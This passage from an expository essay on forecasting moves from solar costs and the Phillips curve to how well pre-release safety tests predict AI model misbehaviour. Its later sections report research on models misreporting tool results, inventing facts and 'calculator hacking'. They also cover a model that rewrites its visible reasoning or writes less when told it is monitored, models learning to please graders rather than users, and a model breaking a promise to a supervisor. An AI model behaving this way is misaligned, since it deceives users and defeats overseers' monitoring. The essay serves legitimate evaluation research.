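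Their forecast for solar panels shows how wide the margin can be. A panel cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 years, the logarithm of the cost had fallen by 0.10 a year on average, and the usual yearly shock was 0.15. We can calculate the forecast for 2030, in 2013 dollars, from their formula:

1. Seventeen years at −0.10 a year is −1.7. Since e^(−1.7) is about 0.18, the central forecast is 0.82 × 0.18, or $0.15 per watt.
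2. With τ = 17 and m = 33, τ + τ²/m is 25.8. Allowing for shocks that carry over raises this to about 47.4. Its square root is 6.9, and multiplying by 0.15 gives a standard error of 1.03 in the logarithm.
3. Two standard errors in the logarithm correspond to a factor of about 7.9 in the price. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about $0.02 to $1.18.

The top of the interval is about 60 times the bottom. The forecast is still useful, because it implies only a 5 per cent chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than they did in 2013.

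Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar energy production, this time without a tested margin of error. On that trend, solar would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review* (2025), it supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of the energy people use. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from its trend. A share of the total can't grow by a constant percentage for ever, because it can't pass 100 per cent. By contrast, the International Energy Agency's high-renewables scenario, in which solar panels would generate 16 per cent of electricity in 2050, looks like an underestimate.

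Knowing why costs fall might help a forecaster. One popular explanation is that manufacturers learn from practice. On this view, known as Wright's law, each doubling of the total quantity ever produced cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from Wright's law with forecasts from time alone, and those from Wright's law were only slightly more accurate. When one method made a large error, the other usually did too.

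If cost is proportional to Q^(−b), where Q is total production (Wright's law), and Q grows like e^(gt), then cost is proportional to e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law. While production grows steadily, the two laws give the same forecast, so data from such a period can't show whether practice lowers the cost. A government deciding whether to subsidise panels needs to know, because faster production will bring prices down sooner if Wright's law is right, but the subsidy will not affect the price if only time matters.

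### When people act on the pattern

The Phillips curve is the best-known case of a regularity that failed after governments tried to use it. In *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates* (1958), the economist A. W. Phillips fitted a curve to British figures for 1861 to 1913, which showed that wages rose faster in years when unemployment was low. The figures for 1948 to 1957 lay close to the same curve, despite the two world wars in between. This was an excellent out-of-sample test by the standards of most unexplained regularities.

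Other economists found a similar relation between unemployment and price inflation in the United States. Many came to see it as a menu from which a government could choose lower unemployment at the cost of somewhat higher inflation. The American figures for the next two decades look like this:

| Year | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 1965 | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
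| 1975 | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 1980 | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The first three rows fit the menu. In 1975, however, both unemployment and inflation were far higher than in 1961.

Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Milton Friedman in 1968 had predicted this kind of failure. They argued that low unemployment goes with higher inflation than people expect, because workers and employers build expected inflation into wages. Suppose inflation equals what people expect plus one percentage point for every point that unemployment is below 6 per cent. While people expect stable prices, a government that holds unemployment at 4 per cent gets 2 per cent inflation. Once people expect 2 per cent, the same unemployment rate brings 4 per cent inflation, and a year later 6 per cent.

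A statistician with figures only from years when inflation expectations were stable would have found a neat curve and no sign that it depended on those expectations, just as a study of the city could not show that the gene's effect might depend on a food everyone there ate. Phillips did have an explanation for the curve, that employers bid up wages when workers are scarce. It was probably right but incomplete, because it left out the need for expectations to stay stable.

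Robert Lucas generalised the argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The relationships in an economic model summarise how people behave, which depends partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy can therefore change the relationships that an economist used to predict its effects. Household spending is one of Lucas's examples. People spend more of a rise in income if they expect it to last. If most past rises lasted, a model fitted to them will overestimate how much people spend out of a temporary tax cut.

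Lucas accepted that the large models of the time were good at short-term forecasts, but he argued that this didn't show they could predict the effects of a new policy. A regularity that is reliable enough for forecasting next quarter's inflation may fail when a government uses it to control inflation. Traders similarly weakened stock-return predictors by using them, though they were responding to the pattern itself rather than to a new policy. Acting on a pattern can also prolong it. Chip makers planned their research for decades around keeping up with Moore's law, which must have helped it last.

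### When explanations lose to "no change"

Lucas's critique persuaded many economists to look for models built on deeper explanations, but exchange rates give reason not to expect too much of such models. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983), Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested three models that explained exchange rates by money supplies, national incomes, interest rates and similar factors. They compared these models with the simple baseline prediction that the exchange rate would not change.

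Meese and Rogoff gave the models a large advantage by supplying the true later values of the explanatory factors, which no real forecaster could have had. The models still failed to beat a forecast of no change at horizons of up to a year. For the dollar against the German mark a year ahead, the typical error was about 13 per cent for the no-change forecast and 16 to 19 per cent for the three models.

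Later economists have found exceptions, but few that lasted. Nelson Mark reported in 1995 that similar models beat the "no change" baseline over three or four years. Jon Faust, John Rogers and Jonathan Wright repeated his test in 2003 using versions of the official statistics published at different dates, and found his result only in versions published within about two years of the one he had used. In her survey *Exchange Rate Predictability* (2013), Barbara Rossi concluded that some explanatory factors help in some periods and for some currencies, and that "no change" remains very hard to beat.

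This does not prove that the explanations were wrong. Charles Engel and Kenneth West showed in 2005 that exchange rates can be nearly unpredictable even if a standard explanation is true. Today's rate depends mostly on what traders expect over many years, so it moves when they learn something new, which nobody can forecast. Even someone who knew next year's interest rates would not know what traders will then expect for the decade after.

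More recently, Engel and Steve Wu found that standard models, which had fitted the dollar's movements badly in the 1970s and 1980s, fit them well in the twenty-first century. They attribute the improvement to central banks' more consistent control of inflation. Fitting past movements is easier than forecasting, but the finding supports Lucas, since the relationships seem to have changed along with policy.

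Friedman and Phelps predicted that a relationship would break down if governments relied on it, and roughly how. They could not have forecast a specific number, such as the inflation rate for 1975, which is the kind of task Meese and Rogoff set. Forecasting next year's number requires both the right explanation and accurate measurements of the causes and their strength, and errors in any of these can make the forecast less accurate than predicting no change.

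### A break in the training of language models

In November 2026, a trend in AI turned out to have changed speed. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of the company's own models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

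The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. A recent model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. The geometric mean of the probability given to the right token therefore rose from about 37 per cent to 47 per cent.

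Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. They did the analysis for METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because under them each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last. Those laws are themselves regularities, found by comparing models of different sizes.

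The earlier trend was less steady than a single line suggests. The score fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which scored about 0.91. The slow line takes more than three and a half years to fall that far. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Anyone who had extrapolated from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have been far too optimistic until 2026.

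How soon will the loss reach 0.70, around which OpenAI expects new "transformative capabilities"? The answer depends almost entirely on which part of the record we project:

| Part of the record | Fall per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's line up to February 2026 | 0.022 | 2 years 9 months |
| GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model, about four years | about 0.06 | about 1 year |
| METR's line since February 2026 | 0.156 | under 5 months |

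The middle row uses Farmer and Lafond's rule, which needs only the first and last points. They found that using more of the record improved forecasts of costs, but relying on that finding here would be a mistake if something new has started to drive progress. Choosing between the rows therefore requires a view about why the loss began to fall faster.

OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and only in small part to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more specific version of this explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it had built up in the meantime. If that is right, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up, the loss should fall more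 slowly once the backlog is gone, and the middle row is a better guide than the bottom one.

Automation could instead make the loss fall even faster than the steep line, because better models would help to produce still better ones. OpenAI reports that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models, and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Nine months of data aren't enough to distinguish automation from catching up, because both would make the loss fall quickly at first.

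The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility; thezvi doubts it, though the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it released GPT-4o in 2024. If the company did not correct for this, the scores before and after the change are not quite comparable. That could distort the slope of the earlier line, but the change came too early to explain a break in 2026. Microsoft has since tested its own base model on the same code, with the same division into tokens, and it scored 0.819, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that the low scores come from a peculiarity of OpenAI's models.

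Whatever the cause, the steep line cannot continue for long. At 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.76 to zero in less than five years, and a model with zero loss would predict every token of the code with certainty. OpenAI does not expect that to be possible, and nobody knows how far above zero the lowest achievable loss is. The price of solar panels in Farmer and Lafond's work had no comparable limit, since a price can keep halving without reaching zero.

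A forecast of the loss is also not yet a forecast of what models will be able to do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train models to solve problems and act as assistants. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his comparison of the losses with a general index of ability in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

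| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Three of these models have almost the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is not the most capable.

The 2026 break does not appear in two measures of ability, ECI and MCI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those a reasoning model writes before it answers. If METR is right, the loss could fall steeply while measured ability kept to its old trend, provided the newer models gained less from the extra writing. Forecasting ability would then require projecting both the loss and the gain from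 extra writing, and OpenAI's record covers only the loss.

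## Whether tests of AI models predicted their behaviour after release

Before a company releases a language model, it tests the model for misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or explaining how to make a poison. If the model misbehaves in 3 of 10,000 test conversations, the company would like to conclude that it will misbehave at about the same rate with real users. This projects a regularity from a sample to a target, and the regularity is usually unexplained. Developers train these models on examples instead of writing rules for them, and they can rarely say why a model misbehaved in some test conversations and not others.

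The sample of test cases may be too small. People send language models billions of queries a day, so a failure that happens once in a million answers will happen thousands of times a day, yet 10,000 tests will probably miss it. If 10,000 tests find no failures, the rule of three only puts the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. The test cases may also be unrepresentative, because testers often write them to be difficult or pick prompts that have caused trouble before. The test environment may also differ from real use. For example, the model may have an imitation of a search engine, or it may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual.

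### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal a hundred times may get dangerous instructions the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this randomness to get more information out of each test. Instead of recording only whether a query produced the misbehaviour, they estimated the probability that it would, which we can call the query's risk. With 1,000 test queries, the method works like this:

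1. Estimate the risk of every query and keep the ten riskiest. The tenth riskiest marks the level that about one query in 100 reaches, and the riskiest marks the level that about one in 1,000 reaches.
2. Convert each risk p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which goes up as the risk goes up.
3. Plot the ten scores against the logarithm of n, where one query in n scores at least that high, and fit a straight line.
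4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score there back into a risk.

A straight line on this plot means that the logarithm of the risk shrinks by the same proportion whenever n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a risk of at least 1 in 10⁶, and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, so we expect it to fall by another third at each step:

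| One query in | has a risk of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Tests |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Tests |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A company with these results would probably have seen no misbehaviour in its 1,000 tests. It should still expect at least one of the first 100,000 users to find a query that produces misbehaviour about once in 60 tries.

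There is a mathematical reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big random sample follow one of only three patterns, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this plot. But Jones and colleagues had to assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern and that ten queries out of 1,000 are extreme enough for that pattern to appear.

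The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Anthropic's Claude wrote 100,000 queries about each. To save computing time, the researchers usually measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating answers. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

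The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the other 28 per cent were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000.

A simpler baseline, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, did worse. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they can lead a company to release a model that it should have fixed.

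In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues generated whole answers and checked them for useful instructions. About three quarters of the time, they correctly predicted whether any query's risk would exceed 50 per cent.

All of this concerns only the size of the sample. The "deployment" queries came from the same source as the test queries, so the cases were exchangeable by design. Real people who want dangerous instructions change their approach when a model refuses, and Jones and colleagues did not study how this affects the forecasts. Their largest simulated deployments were also only about a thousand times the size of the test sets. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extending the line to a sample a million times larger, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

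### The same request in other words

Most safety tests record one answer to one wording of each request. To see how much this leaves out, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent the same 313 harmful requests to five small models that anyone can download. They first took the single answer that each model considered most likely, word by word, and then generated 10,000 answers to every request:

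| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

From the first column alone, the second and third models appear equally safe, and both appear nearly as safe as Phi-4.

Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut. They altered each model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, collected answers from the altered version, and weighted each answer to correct for the alteration. If the altered version gives a certain answer 5 per cent of the time and the original gives it once in 20,000 times, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an answer. The resulting estimates matched those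 from sampling the original model directly, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The shortcut made it practical to test many wordings. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. The new wordings meant much the same as the originals, but some changed the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer to the original wording about once in 5,000 tries, and to the worst rewording 45 per cent of the time. For Phi-4, the risk rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

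These are the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical change is smaller. But with millions of users phrasing requests in their own ways, somebody will use the bad wording. A tester who measures one wording, however precisely, learns little about how the model responds to the same request worded differently.

Angell and colleagues got better results by treating the wordings as a population. From 30 per cent of the 7,725 rewordings, they accurately predicted how likely the remaining 70 per cent were to include one above a given level of risk. The split was random, so rewordings of the same request presumably ended up on both sides. If so, they were predicting the effects of new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the effects of new kinds of request.

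Even on easy questions, a model that answers correctly once may fail on a repeat or a close variant. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four variants right across repeated attempts, the same five passed 85.8 per cent of the families on average, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent.

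Part of this drop arises because a model must get several answers right in a row. Two attempts at each of four variants already make eight answers, and a model with an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each one right will get all eight right only 78 per cent of the time. The five models did better than that, so their errors must have been concentrated in certain families. Kelly and colleagues traced 73 per cent of the wrong answers from the models they tested to visual perception.

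Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96 to 98 per cent accuracy can still fail most tasks that have many steps. At 97 per cent, a model would fail most tasks of 23 or more steps if every step were equally risky. But if the errors are concentrated in certain kinds of step, average accuracy is a poor forecast, because the model may complete a long task made up of steps that suit it and fail a short one that involves counting objects in photographs.

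We also cannot infer the error rate in ordinary use from this benchmark. Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. They needed some filter of this kind because most easy questions no longer reveal any difference between good models. Safety testers choose difficult prompts for a similar reason, since very few requests in a random sample of what people ask would lead a model to misbehave. The failure rate on such a test therefore depends on how the testers chose the cases, much as the risk of diabetes among HNF1A carriers depended on where researchers found them.

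### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by testing new models on conversations that users had with the old ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, remove whatever identifies the user, and discard the rest.
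2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another language model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share that it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as hateful material or encouragement of delusions. The other nine included inventing facts and telling users that a task was finished when it wasn't. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed the company to use their data, so the study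 covered much of ChatGPT's use but not all of it.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are better evidence because the researchers froze them before looking at the outcomes, though they made some of them after the release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, released the model, improved the simulation, and registered a new set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

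They compared the simulation with two baselines. One was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. The other used Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already relied on this collection when deciding whether to release a model, but it covered only nine kinds of forbidden content.

### How the forecasts turned out

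The simulation and the Challenging Prompts could both forecast nine kinds of content. Among these, there were 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would go up or down in 12 of them (92 per cent), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of such changes.

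Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. The prompts drew none from any of the four models, so they gave no prediction either way, which Williams and colleagues counted as a miss each time. A test can't detect a change in something it never provokes, which is a real weakness, but all three misses reflect that same weakness. Without those three cases, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 for the Challenging Prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

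The forecast rates were also close to the real ones in most cases. Across 60 combinations of a behaviour and a release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

A high correlation is easy to get here because some of these behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so any method that ranks them roughly in order will score well. We can calculate from the published rates for GPT-5.4 that the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming the previous model's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

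Some of the individual forecasts show what the simulation could and could not do. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
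| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation almost exactly predicted a threefold increase from GPT-5.4's predecessor to GPT-5.4. A forecast that assumed the two models would behave alike would have missed it.

The simulation's worst forecast is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had looked something up. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became about three times as common as in the previous model, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate would also have been much too low as a forecast, but closer than the simulation's.

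Overall, the simulation did not predict better than the assumption that nothing would change. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and there was no statistical evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66). The score depends on how improbable the observed number of cases was under each forecast, so a large error about a common behaviour, such as inventing facts, worsens the score considerably. Economists who tried to forecast exchange rates also had trouble beating a forecast of no change.

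Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on large changes, beating the previous rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. These are the changes a company most needs to be warned about. But using the previous rate as a forecast assumes no change, so it was bound to do poorly on behaviours selected because they had changed. The company also can't identify those behaviours before the release, when it needs the forecast.

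Before release, a company can see how far the forecast departs from the current rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of more than 1.5 for eight behaviours. The real rate moved in the predicted direction for five of them and in the opposite direction for harassment, inventing facts and calculator hacking. That is a worse record than the 84 or 92 per cent. One reason is that Williams and colleagues judged direction by comparing two simulated rates, which cancels out any error the simulation makes equally for both models. A company would do well to use the same method.

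The comparison with the Challenging Prompts is also weaker than the headline figures suggest. The simulation's forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates were closer than the prompts' for six of nine kinds of content. With the forecasts from before the release, this advantage could have been chance (p = 0.13). With the improved forecasts, it looked convincing (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found a mistake in their calculation of the prompts' forecasts, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. They also found that they had recorded the previous rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the simulation look better. They reported both errors and say the corrected result should not count as confirmation.

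### Dividing the error between environment and conversations

A forecast can fail because users talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the real model works. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running one more simulation after the release, so that they had three rates for each behaviour:

- **A:** GPT-5.4 in the simulation, answering conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. This is the forecast.
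- **B:** GPT-5.4 in the simulation, answering conversations that people had with GPT-5.4.
- **C:** GPT-5.4 in real use.

A, B and C all use the same model. A and B also use the same simulation, so any difference between them must come from the conversations. B and C use the same kind of conversations, so any difference between them must come from the environment. The two errors multiply, so they partly cancel if one makes the estimate too high and the other makes it too low.

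The environment caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced it perfectly, every forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been within a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this.

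OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can make a simulation more faithful but can't control what users will ask. That seems fair for calculator hacking. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only a few months apart and people used them in similar ways, so the conversations were unlikely to cause errors. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work for a model that can do something quite new. For example, if the next model can run a business, old conversations will contain few requests to run one.

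The previous rate also changed over time. For a typical behaviour, it varied more from week to week while one model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI changes a model's standing instructions while it is in service, and users' habits change too. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from a wide span of dates, and now think using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

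A realistic test environment is hardest to build for agents, which use tools over many steps. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on the state of files and websites at that moment. Running an untested model on the real files could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex.

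A third model tested the simulation's realism by trying to tell a real continuation of a task from a simulated one. With a bare imitation of the tools, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give, when the model imitating the tools could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and a read-only connection to the network. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved in this simulation at roughly the same rates as in real use. This result tests only the simulated environment, because the model and the tasks were the ones from real use.

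### Old public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations, so its researchers tested whether outsiders could use the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. People shared these conversations, held with much older models in 2023 and 2024, in exchange for free access. The researchers had newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of them.

The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They still did better than chance, identifying which of two models would misbehave less in 64 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which covers a slightly different set of models, reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates, with 95 per cent of the forecasts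 within a factor of about 11.

GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often when given requests from WildChat as it did with real users, although the models in the original WildChat conversations had never done it. Old requests can therefore trigger new misbehaviour.

The method predicted poorly for behaviour connected with tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll counted six of their categories as mostly of this kind, including misreporting what a tool returned and claiming to work in the background. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others. A few very large errors probably dominate that figure, since the average error for all their categories of misalignment, presumably calculated in another way, was only a factor of 3.6. Still, we would expect the method to do badly here. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain no more than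 two messages from the user, and hardly any involve an agent at work, so using a million of them instead of 100,000 would not have helped.

### Rare failures and the company's own graders

Replaying conversations, even recent ones, reveals only behaviour that happens fairly often. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million replies has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion replies. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of the risky conversations, then correcting for their over-representation. They could also combine their method with Jones and colleagues' extrapolation, which would then start from realistic queries.

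Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is the only new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Their search for new kinds would have caught it before the release, but they ran the search afterwards. We can't tell from one fairly common behaviour how many rarer ones such a search would miss.

OpenAI assessed its own models in all this work, and GPT-5 did the grading. The forecasts and the measured outcomes both depend on the same grader, so they can agree even when both are wrong. If the grader misses half of the invented facts in both the simulation and real use, the forecast will look perfect, but the true rate will be twice the forecast. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already checked for earlier reports, but outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without the private conversations.

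In a separate experiment, an OpenAI model judged 15 models from four companies. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge a related worry, that it may have been "marking its own homework". Replacing the judge with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but the two judges might share the same preferences. It is more reassuring that the ranking of 11 of these models closely matched one from Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic developed.

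For several kinds of misbehaviour, the grader also needs to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. For example, it can tell an invented fact from an honest mistake only if the reasoning shows that the model had the right information. This makes the newest forecasts harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation of the company's internal coding work. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many of the more serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in this simulation, over more than 54,000 tasks. But Astra is also much better at changing its visible reasoning on request. It did so in 60.9 per cent of tests with reasoning of a certain length, against 16.1 per cent for Sol, and it sometimes wrote less when told that someone was monitoring it. Astra may well misbehave less often, but a grader that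 relies on visible reasoning would also raise fewer flags if the misbehaviour had become harder to see.

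## Different causes behind the same good test results

OpenAI can replay old conversations to forecast how often a model will misbehave, but the replays don't show why the model behaves well the rest of the time. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another language model or a program that runs automatic checks) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever it predicts a grader will reward.

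Suppose two coding assistants differ only in this respect:

| Situation | Does what users want | Does what the grader rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Test: the grader rewards a working program | Writes a working program | Writes a working program |
| Test: the grader rewards admitting failure | Admits that it failed | Admits that it failed |
| Real use: a monitor rewards reports of success without checking them | Admits that it failed | Reports success |
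| Real use: no grader or monitor | Admits that it failed | Hard to predict |

If we start out 80 per cent confident that we have the first kind of assistant, we should still be 80 per cent confident after it passes a million tests like those in the top two rows, because the second kind would pass them too.

Writing tests in which the grader and the user want different things may not solve the problem, because somebody has to score those tests too, and a model that realises this can side with the user just to get a better score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that decided to side with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that.

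### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, got around this by changing a model's beliefs before the test instead of telling it anything during the test:

1. They picked a choice in programming that has no right answer, such as whether to put single or double quotation marks around text.
2. They had a language model write thousands of fake memos, news articles and papers, in which the grader preferred single quotation marks and users preferred double ones. They trained a copy of the model on these documents.
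3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used single quotation marks.

The first copy will use single quotation marks more often than the second if the model follows its grader, and less often if it follows users. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

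The documents had to describe two parties with conflicting preferences. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and the models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. A model that switched to single quotation marks might therefore have been trying to please its users.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exceptions came from the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned that way, so the training may have been too weak to reverse that preference.

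The next experiment used four versions of o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whether its rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. This increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two. When the documents set two of the grader's rivals against each other, the results changed little from stage to stage. If later versions had simply been better at absorbing documents, the gaps between those rivals should have grown too.

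A further experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

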